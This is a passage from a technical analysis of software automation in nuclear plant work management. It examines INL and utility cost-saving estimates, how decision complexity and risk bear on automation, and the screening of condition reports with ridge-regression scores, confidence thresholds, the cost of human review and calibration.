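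On these assumptions, human checking would reduce a unit's annual saving by $3.5 million to $7 million from the ceiling, leaving a saving of 38 to 57 per cent of the present cost. Neither fraction was measured, and the real one would differ from step to step. Setting a report's severity takes about three minutes on average, and much of that is probably spent reading the report. A specialist who reads the whole report before confirming the software's answer may therefore save very little time. Drafting is more promising, because a planner can usually read a set of instructions faster than write one. But checking a draft against the drawings and manuals could take as long as the original work.

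Some of the steps the researchers count as saved are human checks. They assign a 100 per cent saving to the review and approval of work packages and to the final check that a package is complete, and an 81 per cent saving to the maintenance supervisor's approval of finished work. Together these three savings are worth about $1.6 million a year. A plant that let software draft packages would have more reason to keep a human reviewer, at least at first, so it would probably lose this part of the saving first. The researchers also assign a 100 per cent saving to the planner's walkdown, but that can apply only to the paperwork, since somebody still has to go and look at the equipment.

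The eight decision steps closest to reactor safety account for only about $440,000, or 3 per cent, of the maximum saving. They concern operability, safety significance, severity, the technical specifications, and effects on reactivity, reactor coolant, backup equipment and containment. The researchers treat all eight as wholly or almost wholly automatable, although the law may limit what a plant can hand over to software. A plant could leave these steps entirely to people and still pursue the other 97 per cent of the saving. On cost alone, there is little reason to start with the decisions where an error would matter most.

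Even with full automation, the saving would also be smaller because the researchers convert minutes saved into dollars without subtracting the cost of buying, testing and maintaining the software. Nor does saving time necessarily save money. If software takes a minute and a half off each condition report, the plant gains 150 hours a year, spread across several people who all still have jobs to do. The plant saves money only if it then reduces overtime, hires fewer contractors or leaves posts unfilled. Otherwise, staff have more time for other work, which may be worth having at plants that struggle to replace retiring planners.

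Automation could also bring benefits that the estimate leaves out. Murray lists more reliable equipment, better work packages, smaller stocks of spare parts and lower costs for rushed orders, but gives no separate dollar values for them. The $14.0 million is therefore a ceiling only on the labour saved in these steps.

### A utility's much smaller estimate

Southern Nuclear, which runs nuclear plants in the south-eastern United States, has examined a narrower set of changes with INL and the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy. *Development of a Technical, Economic, and Risk Assessment Framework* (Spangler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the method they used. A utility maps an existing process, uses the map to model its time and cost, then adds a proposed technology to the model and compares the results. It also considers whether the technology is feasible and what could go wrong with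 it.

Sargent & Lundy's *A Risk and Economics-informed Evaluation of Work Management Automation Technologies* describes three projects. One would gather the reports and schedules that staff need for their weekly planning meetings. Another, an assistant for screening new work, would help decide whether a job needs an outage, how much planning it needs and how urgent it is. The third would bundle related jobs and detect schedule conflicts.

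Much of this needs only simple software. To estimate a job's hours, for example, the scheduling tool would find similar past work orders and average their hours. The first project, which aims to automate meeting preparation, also casts doubt on one of the zeros in the INL map. The meetings differ, but gathering documents for them is similar work.

Plant staff estimated the present costs, and the analysts calculated the savings from projected reductions in the staff's work. They did this for a site with two reactor units, then extended the result to the company's fleet of four sites. They concluded that fleet-wide savings could exceed $1 million a year. If every site had two units, that would be about $125,000 per unit, less than a hundredth of the INL figure.

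Most of this gap comes from a difference in scope. Sargent & Lundy's chart of the fleet's present spending on these tasks ends at $1.6 million a year, while Al Rashdan and colleagues put the whole of work management at $18.4 million for a single unit. A saving of more than $1 million out of at most $1.6 million would be over 60 per cent, not far from INL's 76 per cent. The two estimates therefore roughly agree on how much of a task software can remove, but they differ in how many tasks they cover. The utility's choice of three limited projects may be a better guide to what a plant would try first.

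Neither estimate is a measured result. Sargent & Lundy also quote benefits of automation "across industries", including a 25 per cent fall in operating costs and a 60 per cent fall in error rates, but these are weak evidence for nuclear plants. An earlier presentation of the pilot, McCague's *Work Week Management Process Innovation* (2024), ranks sample projects by complexity and return on investment over two years. In related work with the same partners, Kovesdi, Spangler and colleagues (2024) expect their ten-step redesign method to reduce backlogs and maintenance costs. They note in *Development of Human and Technology Integration Guidance for Work Optimization* that the benefits they show come from modelling, not from a specific plant.

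### From estimates to use

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) does not appear to have revised its estimate. Its public list of reports, *Plant Modernization*, still includes the August 2024 study, and its programme slides list work management automation as continuing research (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025).

Plants have begun to use such tools. One utility uses MIRACLE, the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) software from which Al Rashdan and colleagues developed their functions, to help screen condition reports. Slides from INL (2024) describe a pilot in which a vendor built a chatbot to draft the evaluation that an engineer writes after a committee has decided how to handle a reported problem. The plant supplied completed work orders, procedures and design documents to train the chatbot.

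Southern Nuclear has gone further with tools that its own employees built. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, reports thousands of documented uses across the company's fleet, in maintenance, operations, safety and performance. One tool helps managers review measures of plant performance, a task similar to the post-execution work in the INL map. The company says the tools have made maintenance more efficient and decisions better informed, but a count of uses doesn't measure how many hours they saved or how much of that time staff then spent checking the answers.

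## How decision complexity affects the choice

Al Rashdan and colleagues counted no AI saving for risk screening because they considered it "too risky and complex" to automate. Risk and complexity are separate reasons, since a decision is complex if the right answer is hard to reach and risky if a wrong answer does harm. Many work decisions are only one of the two. "Complex" is also too vague to check by itself. A planner who calls a job complex may mean that the records leave out many of the facts or that the procedure is forty pages long, and software might handle the long procedure but not the missing facts.

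### What makes a decision complex

A plant can break complexity into four questions:

- Does the record contain the facts needed to decide?
- Does a written rule settle the answer?
- How many similar cases has the plant already decided under the same rule?
- How far does the answer depend on other work under way?

Even simple decisions can go wrong when facts are missing. In one INL demonstration, software labelled a condition report while someone typed it. It labelled "Valve packing is leaking" as not a condition adverse to quality (CAQ), and did the same for a longer version that named the valve and its location. The label changed to CAQ when the writer added that the same leak was three drops a minute.

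Some facts are also more likely to be in a record than others. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes software that extracts facts from maintenance work orders, mainly by fixed rules. The software correctly identified the component in 96.2 per cent of cases and how it had failed in 88.9 per cent. It found a root cause in only 62 per cent, but every cause it found was correct. People who write work orders nearly always say what broke but often don't know why. The test used 400 synthetic work orders from a rice-processing plant, and *Plant Memory* calls the figures optimistic, so the ranking of the three results is more useful than the exact percentages.

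An unclear rule made classification less accurate in a test on 100 operator logs, the short notes that operators keep of what they did. An expert had marked which entries described equipment starting up, shutting down or failing. A simple statistical model had an F1 score of 90.0 per cent on startups and 87.3 per cent on shutdowns, but only 73.6 per cent on failures. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged entries that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of entries that should have been flagged and were). Log entries usually state outright that a pump started, but whether something counts as a failure depends on a definition. In a related test, the language model counted a tripped breaker as a failure and the expert did not.

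Past decisions are useful examples only if the plant would decide the same way today. Some decisions, such as those about significant conditions adverse to quality (SCAQs), are so rare that a single plant has almost no examples.

Better records of a job can't remove its dependence on other work. A worker can tell whether half the lights in a room have failed by checking only that room, but whether a crew can safely repack a valve next Tuesday depends on what else is out of service that day, so the answer may change on Monday.

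### Consequence and reversibility

Plant staff need to separately consider what would happen if a decision were wrong and how long they would have to correct it, because the four questions don't cover either.

| Decision | Difficulty | Effect of a wrong answer | Last chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up when a required test is due | Very easy | The plant may miss the test and breach its technical specifications | Before the test window closes |
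| Labelling the report of dried boric acid | Moderate | A leak that could affect safety gets too little attention | Before staff rely on the label |
| Predicting when a report will close | Hard | Planners allow too much or too little time | At any time, with a new estimate |
| Judging the risk of two jobs in the same week | Very hard | The plant runs with less backup than anyone intended | Before the crews start |

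Working out when a test is due is the easiest of these decisions and one of the more dangerous to get wrong. It still suits full automation, as long as staff check the data the query uses. If someone entered the wrong test interval years ago, the query will return the wrong date every time, and nobody will have a reason to suspect an error.

Complex decisions can also be candidates for automation when the equipment involved is not safety-related. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* describes a pilot with the utility PSEG Nuclear and the firm PKMJ Technical Services. The software is meant to recognise developing equipment faults from plant data and issue work orders automatically. Diagnosing a fault from sensor readings is much harder than reading a due date, but the pilot covers the circulating water system,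 which affects how much power the plant can generate and is not safety-related. A false alarm there would probably lead to an unnecessary inspection, and a missed fault would reduce electricity output.

### Five decisions from easy to hard

The table applies the four questions to five typical decisions. The ratings and their order are a judgement.

| Decision | Facts in the record? | Written rule? | Past examples? | Depends on other work? |
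|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup: how late may this preventive task run? | Yes | Yes, exact | Not needed | No |
| Sorting short text: does this report concern equipment? | Usually | Partly | Thousands | Rarely |
| Estimating duration: when will this report close? | Often not | No | Thousands, but inconsistent | Yes |
| Applying a long standard: does this event count as a failure? | Often not | Yes, with many exceptions | Few | Sometimes |
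| Judging combined risk: can these jobs share a week? | Spread over many records | In part | Few for any one combination | Entirely |

Estimating a duration and applying a long standard could be ranked in either order. No rule determines a duration, but an estimate can be somewhat wrong and still be useful, whereas applying the standard means deciding whether or not an event counts as a failure. INL has tested software on both tasks.

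### Predicting when a report will close

For the duration test, Al Rashdan and colleagues used about 78,000 condition reports from one utility, each with the number of days from its origination to its completion. A simple model predicted that number by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the reports, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on every report.

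On average, the model's predictions accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in closure times, a measure called R². A perfect model would score 100 per cent, and one that always guessed the average closure time would score zero. The model scored between about 30 and 45 per cent on the first several years of reports, then got worse, and in some periods did no better than chance.

The researchers attribute most of this to missing information. Two work orders might both be for fixing a leak on the same valve, but one takes 10 days and the other takes 15. If the difference came from an out-of-stock part, more training on the text would not reveal it.

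The researchers then gave the model other fields from the same records, including the priority, the CAQ label, the equipment's criticality and various notes. R² rose to 52 per cent. This supports their explanation, but the figure may overstate how well the model would perform at a plant, because one of the added fields was "action taken". If staff fill it in only after work begins, a planner would not have it when the estimate is due.

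Longer reports were also easier to predict, up to a point. R² was about 30 per cent for reports of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 58 per cent for those of average length, 365 tokens. The researchers therefore had a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, expand 511 reports of fewer than 100 tokens, for which R² was 32.7 per cent. Expanding them to 150 tokens raised R² to 35.4 per cent, but expanding them to 365 lowered it to 25.5 per cent. A person who writes a longer report usually adds facts about the fault, but the language model had no further facts to add.

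A plant that wants better estimates would therefore probably gain more from recording whether the parts are in stock than from buying a larger model. In the meantime, software may still give better estimates than staff. Al Rashdan and colleagues cite an earlier INL study in which software predicted durations poorly but still did better than staff, who also lacked the missing facts. When a decision is hard for both people and software and a mistake is easy to correct, even a weak model can be worth using, preferably one that gives planners a range instead of a single date.

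### Applying a long standard

NEI 99-02, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline for the performance figures that plants report to the NRC, has intricate definitions of which events count as equipment failures. A pump has "failed to run" if it stops after starting successfully and running for an hour. Failures during a test after maintenance don't count unless the cause was unrelated to the maintenance. A solenoid valve is defined to include its breaker or fuse and its control circuit, so a wiring fault can count as a valve failure.

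Al Rashdan and colleagues asked Phi-3 mini whether each of the 100 log entries described a failure. They gave it instructions written by an expert, then added the guideline's definitions for eight combinations of equipment and failure, along with its equipment boundaries.

| Material given to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 76.3% |
| With equipment boundaries | 74.8% |
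| With failure definitions | 75.6% |
| With both | 75.7% |

Answering "failure" every time would have scored about 67 per cent. The researchers concluded that the extracts had made the model worse, and suggested that generative AI at the time could not follow several pages of definitions.

The scores are too close to support the first conclusion. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged failures, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of wrong answers. With 100 entries, few combinations of whole numbers fit the published scores. With the expert's instructions alone, the model appears to have correctly flagged 45 failures and given 28 wrong answers (90/118, or 76.3 per cent). With both extracts, it appears to have correctly flagged 42 and given 27 wrong answers (84/111, or 75.7 per cent). On this reading, the model made one fewer mistake with the guideline than without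 it, so it is fair to conclude that the extracts made no measurable difference.

The test also doesn't separate the difficulty of applying a rule from the difficulty of working with missing information. To apply the rule about pumps, a reader must know how long the pump had been running, whether the run was a test after maintenance, and what caused it to stop. A one-line log entry may include none of this, and then even an engineer with the guideline open could not apply it. The expert had also labelled the entries for an earlier test that did not involve the guideline, so the labels may not follow its definitions. If they don't, a model that applied NEI 99-02 perfectly would have received a lower score for doing so.

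A much shorter addition did help. Phi-3 mini scored 70.5 per cent with the best instructions it had generated for itself. The expert found that many of its mistakes concerned equipment that staff had switched off on purpose, and wrote new instructions explaining that a failure must be unexpected. The score rose to 76.3 per cent. The gain on new entries could be smaller, because the expert had seen the model's errors on the same 100 entries before writing the instructions. Still, a plant with a long standard may do better to have an engineer turn it into a few explicit questions than to give the software the whole document.

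In a separate trial, the researchers asked Phi-3 mini whether NEI 99-02 covered a breaker that had tripped because of nearby welding, and told it not to make assumptions. It answered yes and said that "URI" stood for "Unavailability Reporting and Investigation". In the guideline, it means "Unreliability Index". Anyone who used the guideline regularly would notice this mistake, but a mistake about an exception to the pump rule, stated just as confidently, would be harder to spot.

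These results date from 2024 and come from a model chosen partly because the extracts were short enough for it to process, so they are weak evidence about current models. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests newer models on the exam that reactor operators take for their licences. Even a high mark on that exam would not show that a model can label log entries correctly, because examiners write questions that a candidate can answer, and nobody makes sure that a log entry contains the facts needed to label it. A plant could cheaply repeat the INL test with a current model, using entries that contain the facts the guideline requires and that an expert has labelled according to it.

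Until then, *Plant Memory* describes a cautious way to use a language model on this kind of decision. Fixed rules extract each fact, and the language model provides a second reading. If the two differ, the model can't overwrite the rules' answer, but the fact moves up the list of items for a person to review.

### Where the time goes

The difficulty of a single decision also varies from case to case. One scoping check in the INL map is whether a job could disturb the nuclear reaction. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that this check is trivial for most work orders and takes around an hour for about one in ten. They average this to six minutes per work order, which counts the trivial checks as taking no time.

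Operations staff make this check on about 3,750 orders a year. About 375 hard cases take 375 hours on these figures, and the other 3,375 take no time. Software that cleared every easy order and referred the rest to a person would therefore save almost none of the $75,000 that the check costs. The same arithmetic applies to the operability determination and to most of the other scoping checks. The easy cases must really take some time, if only to open the order, and clearing them would spare staff some interruptions. But most of the labour goes into cases where someone has to open the drawings and procedures, and software would have to handle those to produce the savings in the INL estimate.

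Several of these checks also involve assessing a job "in conjunction with other scheduled work", but the proposed automation mostly leaves that part out. To check for effects on the nuclear reaction and on reactor coolant, the software would use the work order, equipment lists, procedures and similar documents, but not the schedule. For backup equipment, the map lists the schedule as an input, but neither of the two functions assigned to the step uses it. They would establish that a pump has a backup, but not whether another crew plans to take that backup apart on the same day. Only the check for clashes with required tests compares dates. The researchers nonetheless count all the time spent on these checks as saved.

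### How a plant screens risk

Risk screening, which US plants must do before maintenance, deals with those combinations directly. It relies on the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways in which equipment failures and other events could combine to damage the reactor core. Each failure in the model has a probability, and software works out the overall risk. To screen a job, staff have to:

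1. Work out which equipment the job will make unavailable, and for how long.
2. List everything else that will be out of service during that time.
3. Run the model with all that equipment marked as unavailable.
4. Compare the result with the plant's limits, consider hazards that the model doesn't cover, and decide whether to go ahead, move the job or add protection.

A simplified example shows why the combination matters. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the same equipment, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

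| Work under way | Chance of losing cooling when needed | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Pump A out for repair | 1 in 100 | 100 times higher |
| Work on pump B's power supply, which raises its chance of failure to 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| Both jobs at once | 1 in 10 | 1,000 times higher |

Doing both jobs on the same day makes the risk 1,000 times higher, but someone who assessed them separately and added the increases would expect it to be only about 110 times higher. Neither work order mentions the other pump. Moving one job to the next day avoids the combination. Real models contain far more combinations, as well as single causes, such as a flood, that could disable both pumps.

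Al Rashdan and colleagues would leave this work to experts. They also say that AI might help to optimise risk, but that this question was outside the scope of their study. Their zero therefore partly reflects what they chose to study, and they did not test any software on the task.

The case for more automation starts with the third step, which software already does because it requires multiplying thousands of probabilities. The second step is largely a query of the schedule and the list of equipment out of service, which ordinary software can run whenever either one changes. That leaves people with the first and last steps. At the researchers' rate of $200 an hour, the yearly screening time is about 300 hours for single jobs and 940 hours for each week's combined work, or about 24 hours a week in total.

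The first step requires more information than the text of a work order contains. An order to repack a valve doesn't show that isolating the valve will shut off a cooling line, or which pump that line serves. Mandelli and Wang (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Extract Health Information from Textual Data*, met the same limit when they tried to extract the condition of equipment from plant reports. They combined language software with diagrams of what each component consists of, what it does and what it depends on. In a diagram of a centrifugal pump, for instance, the shaft, impeller, bearing and motor belong to the pump, and the pump serves the function of raising fluid pressure. The method is promising for risk screening because the diagrams supply connections that a system engineer would know but the text leaves out. However, the paper's examples concern single pumps, and someone would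 have to draw and maintain diagrams for the rest of the plant.

A mistake in the first step would also be hard to notice. If software missed that the valve job shuts off a cooling line, the risk model would treat the line as available and calculate no increase in risk. That result would be wrong even though the calculation was done correctly. A plant could reduce this danger by letting software add equipment to the unavailable list but allowing only people to remove it. Some jobs would then look riskier than they are, and engineers would spend time correcting those assessments.

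The INL view is strongest at the last step. The crew may need scaffolding next to the cables for pump B, or a storm may be due on the day of the job. If the model has no entry for either, its result will not change, so someone has to notice the hazard. Software could help by listing the jobs planned in the same room or checking the forecast. But no complete list exists of the hazards a model leaves out, so a plant cannot test whether software has found them all.

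### How staff choose compensatory actions

The INL estimate also leaves compensatory actions to experienced staff. Coordinators from maintenance, operations and engineering each review three-quarters of all condition reports, spending about a minute per report considering whether the problem could get worse before anyone repairs it. In a unit with 6,000 reports a year, each coordinator would review 4,500. Maintenance would then act on 360 of them, operations on 420 and engineering on 60.

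The coordinator first decides whether a problem can wait and then, if it can't, what to do about it. More than nine times out of ten, the problem can wait. The first decision resembles sorting short texts, since a report of water dripping near an electrical panel reads differently from one about a typing error in a procedure. The INL map lists the report as the only input. To learn from past cases, though, software would also need a record of which reports led to an action, and the database may not include actions such as placing a bucket under a leak.

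Deciding what to do is harder to automate, even when the action is simple. Maintenance staff might close a panel door to keep dust off electrical parts, but they need to know that the door still latches, which the report may not mention. Operations staff sometimes use their procedures to choose a different arrangement of plant equipment. The new arrangement can change which backups are available, so a temporary measure for one fault may affect the risk of every other job that week.

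Missing an urgent report is also much worse than flagging a harmless one. A coordinator loses a minute checking a harmless report, but a spreading leak that the software misses may do its damage before the screening meeting. Checking a report takes so little time that letting software remove reports from the coordinators' view isn't justified. A plant could instead use software to put urgent reports at the top of the list. Coordinators would still look at every report, so the plant would save no labour, but someone would get to the leak sooner.

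## Screening condition reports with a confidence score

The best-documented use of software in work management is deciding whether a condition report describes a condition adverse to quality (CAQ). Utilities have labelled hundreds of thousands of past reports, so researchers can train software on them and count how often its labels differ from the screening staff's. The software gives each report a score, and the plant decides which scores are clear enough to act on without human review.

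### From text to label

Al Rashdan and colleagues compared several ways of labelling CAQs, and the simplest was the most accurate. It scores a report by adding up the weights of its words, as the model that predicted closure times does.

Plant staff write in shorthand, so the text needs cleaning first. The researchers expanded abbreviations ("Bkr" became "breaker"), corrected common misspellings and deleted duplicate or nearly empty records. They also compiled a list of about 116,000 personal names to remove from reports, because software can wrongly treat a rare surname as an informative word. They combined common phrases such as "high-pressure coolant injection" into single terms.

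The software then gives each term a value by a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A term gets a high value if it is frequent in this report but rare in others. One common version is:

*value = share of the report's words × ln(all reports ÷ reports containing the term)*

Suppose "boron" makes up 2 of the 40 words in a report and appears in 1,000 of 100,000 reports. Its value is 0.05 × ln(100), or about 0.23. The word "the" appears in nearly every report, so its value is close to zero.

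Next, a method called ridge regression learns how strongly each term points to a CAQ. It looks at past reports, marked 1 if the utility called them CAQs and 0 if not, and chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

*sum of (mark − score)² + λ × sum of (weight)²*

The first part makes the scores match the marks. The second part penalises large weights, and the constant λ sets how severe the penalty is. Without the penalty, a term that appeared only once, in a report that happened to be a CAQ, could get an enormous weight.

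The table shows how the software might score the report of dried boric acid. The weights are invented.

| Term | Value in this report | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 0.10 |
| boron | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| leak | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| inactive | 0.15 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| Score | | | 0.57 |

If the plant's threshold is 0.5, the software labels this report a CAQ. If training had given "inactive" a weight of −2, the score would be about 0.39 and the software would miss the CAQ. Anyone can trace such a mistake to a word, which is harder with a neural network.

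The method mostly ignores word order. "There was a leak but no damage" and "there was damage but no leak" contain almost the same words, and the method can tell them apart only if it treats phrases such as "no leak" as single terms. It still has an advantage over rules that people write by hand. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes a rule that flags any mention of high-pressure safety injection. The rule would also flag a report that an operator came late to a training session about that system. A trained model can learn that "late" and "training" make a report less likely to need flagging.

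### Results on 879,485 reports

Al Rashdan and colleagues used reports from five utilities and compared the software's labels with the utilities' own. The last column shows the results scaled to a reactor unit with 6,000 reports a year.

| Utility's label | Software's label | Reports | Per 6,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | CAQ | 133,898 | 913 |
| CAQ | Not a CAQ (missed CAQ) | 28,048 | 191 |
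| Not a CAQ | CAQ (false alarm) | 30,196 | 206 |
| Not a CAQ | Not a CAQ | 687,348 | 4,689 |

Precision was 81.6 per cent, so about one in five reports that the software labelled as CAQs was a false alarm. Recall was 82.7 per cent, so it missed about one CAQ in six. If a plant accepted every label without review, it would miss nearly four CAQs a week.

The software's labels matched the utilities' on 93.4 per cent of all reports. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every report "not a CAQ" would match on 81.6 per cent without identifying any CAQs.

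The researchers also list a baseline that labels every report a CAQ, but they mistakenly give its precision as 0. About 162,000 of the reports were CAQs, so the baseline's precision is 18.4 per cent, which is consistent with the F1 score of 31.1 per cent they list for it.

A plant may get somewhat worse results than these. The team probably scored each report with a model that had not been trained on it, as in the closure-time test, although the description of this test doesn't include that detail. Even then, a model trained on reports from all years has an advantage over one at a plant, which has to label next year's reports after training only on past ones.

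The researchers also tried replacing or extending the word values with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Words with similar meanings, such as "example" and "demonstration", have similar embeddings. Some of the embeddings came from the language models Falcon and MiniLM. All of the versions with embeddings did worse than the word values alone.

| Method | F1 score | Missed CAQs per 6,000 reports | False alarms per 6,000 reports |
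|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, ridge regression | 82.1% | 191 | 206 |
| MiniLM, nearest neighbours | 75.7% | 330 | 189 |
| TF-IDF with word vectors, ridge regression | 75.2% | 266 | 287 |
| MiniLM, decision trees | 73.6% | 265 | 338 |
| Falcon, ridge regression | 70.0% | 304 | 384 |
| Falcon, decision trees | 68.1% | 326 | 401 |
| MiniLM, ridge regression | 65.7% | 323 | 492 |
| Falcon, nearest neighbours | 63.9% | 459 | 293 |

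The published F1 scores for the two nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar past reports, do not quite match the published counts. The difference is too small to change which method came first.

EPRI's guide gives nearly opposite advice. It rates logistic regression, a close relative of ridge regression, as a poor fit for screening, and says deep neural networks give the best results if experts build them well. Nuclearn, which sells AI software to nuclear plants, wrote the guide under contract to EPRI and based these ratings on anecdotal experience. For the CAQ label, the INL count is stronger evidence. But the INL team used language models only to turn reports into numbers for a separate classifier, and did not train a whole network on condition reports. Falcon and MiniLM are also several years old, so a plant should test a current model before ruling one out.

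### Two thresholds and a middle band

A single threshold makes the software label every report, including those with middling scores. Adding a second threshold lets it label only the reports with very low or very high scores and send the rest to people. The split below is invented, but its total number of CAQs matches the INL data.

| Score | Reports | CAQs among them | Who decides | Software's mistakes |
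|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 3,800 | 38 | Software: "not a CAQ" | 38 missed CAQs |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 1,600 | 479 | A specialist | |
| Above 0.95 | 600 | 588 | Software: "CAQ" | 12 false alarms |

Here the software decides 4,400 of the 6,000 reports, or 73 per cent, and makes 50 mistakes. Specialists would read the other 1,600, including most of the hard ones, and would also make some mistakes. If the software decided all 6,000 with one threshold, it would make about 397 mistakes, as in the INL test.

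The real middle band could be much larger. Al Rashdan and colleagues give results at only one threshold for each method, so their counts don't show how many mistakes had confident scores. In EPRI's example of a typical screening model, only about 40 per cent of reports get high-confidence labels.

Because a missed CAQ is usually worse than a false alarm, a plant could set a stricter threshold for dismissing reports than for labeling them as CAQs. For example, the software could assign the CAQ label at a score of 0.90 or higher but dismiss a report only if its score is below 0.02.

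Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges (2021), in *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, presented another version at an NRC workshop. In this design for the utility Exelon, the score estimates whether a report has a significant impact:

- Below 50 per cent, the report gets no further review.
- Between 50 and 80 per cent, a system engineer checks the effect on the equipment's function.
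- Above 80 per cent, a committee reviews the report.

The software can dismiss a report without human review, but it needs a person to declare one significant. A cut-off of 50 per cent looks far too high if the score is a true probability, because a report at 49 per cent would have almost an even chance of being significant and nobody would look at it. The design could still work if significant reports rarely score just below 50, but a plant would have to check that.

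In testing, a neural network alone missed 6 per cent of the real issues, and 3 per cent of its alarms were false. A further classification stage reduced the misses to 2 per cent but raised the share of alarms that were false to 20 per cent. Alvey and colleagues preferred this balance because misses could have regulatory consequences, while false alarms only make the process less efficient.

These percentages are not comparable with the INL results because, by Exelon's definition, only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of reports were adverse to quality, against 18 per cent in the five-utility data. The share of false alarms also depends on how common real issues are. If real issues were more common in the test set than in a plant's daily reports, more than one alarm in five would be false in practice.

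### When a review is worth its cost

Paying a person to check a label makes financial sense when:

*chance the label is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × cost of the error > cost of the review*

A three-minute review at $200 an hour costs $10. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those, the review pays off when an average error costs more than $10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.70), or about $1,430.

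The same calculation applies to a whole band of reports. In the two-threshold example, the software dismisses 3,800 reports, of which 38 are CAQs. Reviewing all 3,800 would cost $38,000 a year and catch about 27 of the 38 CAQs, at roughly $1,430 each.

The break-even cost rises quickly as the software improves or reviewers become less attentive:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 30% |
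|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $220 | $290 | $670 |
| 1% | $1,110 | $1,430 | $3,330 |
| 0.1% | $11,100 | $14,300 | $33,300 |

The catch rate in the example is an assumption. A plant could measure its own by mixing known wrong labels into the reviewers' work and counting how many they correct.

The rule leaves out the possibility that reviewers change correct labels to wrong ones. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors fixes 7. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 990 correct labels, the review adds about 10 new errors. It might still be worthwhile if the 7 fixed errors were missed CAQs and the 10 new ones were false alarms, because false alarms are usually less serious.

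EPRI approaches the question from the other side and asks how confident the software must be before a plant lets it decide. Its formula is:

*minimum confidence = cost of a wrong label ÷ (value of a correct label + cost of a wrong label)*

In EPRI's example, automating a report correctly saves $100 and automating it wrongly costs $2,400, so the minimum confidence score is 2,400 ÷ (2,400 + 100), or 96 per cent. At that score, automating 100 more reports would save $9,600 on the 96 correct ones and lose $9,600 on the 4 errors. At 95 per cent, it would save $9,500 and lose $12,000.

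This formula gives the same answer as the review rule if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70 per cent, the minimum confidence in EPRI's example falls from 96 to about 94 per cent, because human review then prevents fewer errors. Inattentive reviewers therefore weaken the case for human review, although improving the review may be the better remedy.

The average cost of an error is the hardest number to estimate, because a few errors may account for most of the total. Suppose that of 1,000 missed CAQs, 999 cost $500 each and one contributes to an equipment failure that costs $5 million. The average is about $5,500, of which $5,000 comes from that one report. A plant with no such failure in its records would estimate $500 and wrongly conclude that reviewing the dismissed reports was a waste.

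Plants can partly avoid this problem by applying the rule to groups of similar reports. A missed CAQ about reactor coolant is likely to cost far more than one about paperwork, so coolant reports justify more review than paperwork reports with the same score. The rule also counts only money, but a US plant must correct its CAQs regardless of the calculation.

The error rate for one label also understates how often a whole report contains an error, because screening fills in several fields. EPRI calculates that if each field is right 95 per cent of the time, about 86 per cent of reports with three automated fields have no errors, compared with about 60 per cent of reports with ten. This assumes that errors in different fields are independent.

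### Checking what a score means

The review rule depends on the actual probability that a label is wrong, which a raw score may not give. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of labels that are correct. Out of 1,000 reports labelled with 98 per cent confidence, about 980 should have correct labels. If only 940 do, the error rate is 6 per cent instead of 2, and the error cost above which a review is worthwhile is a third of what the plant expected.

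A ridge regression score is a sum of weights, not a probability, so it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A report full of words such as "lights" and "carpet", for example, might score below 0. To convert the scores to probabilities, a plant can take reports that it kept out of training, sort them into bands by score, and count the CAQs in each band. If 12 per cent of the reports scoring around 0.3 are CAQs, a new report with a score near 0.3 has about a 12 per cent chance of being one.

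More complex models can have the opposite problem. A model that has partly memorised its training reports tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, even to new reports that it gets wrong. EPRI warns that tuning a model for accuracy can cause this. The model's overall accuracy may improve while it makes more confident mistakes, which nobody reviews.

Staff need to check many labels to show that errors are rare. If they check 300 random labels and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally sure that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need to check about 3,000 labels and find no mistakes. EPRI recommends checking 5 to 10 per cent of automated labels in the long term, and says that reviewers should not know which reports are in the sample.

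Calibration can also worsen when the reports themselves change, not just when a plant changes its CAQ criteria. For example, a new phone app may lead staff to write shorter descriptions, and renaming a maintenance team can cause errors in a model that uses the team's name. EPRI suggests using a second program to detect unfamiliar reports and send them to people, since a model can give a high confidence score to a report unlike any in its training data.

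Once the software labels the easy reports, people stop producing new labels for them, which causes a problem when the plant retrains the model. A new model trained on the old model's labels learns the old model's mistakes and becomes more confident in them. EPRI therefore advises leaving automated labels out of the training data and giving extra weight to labels that people checked. The plant can use the random sample both to test the current model and to train the next one.

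### When the human labels are wrong

Every figure in the INL test measures agreement with utility staff, who also make mistakes, so a "missed CAQ" may be a report that staff wrongly classified as a CAQ.

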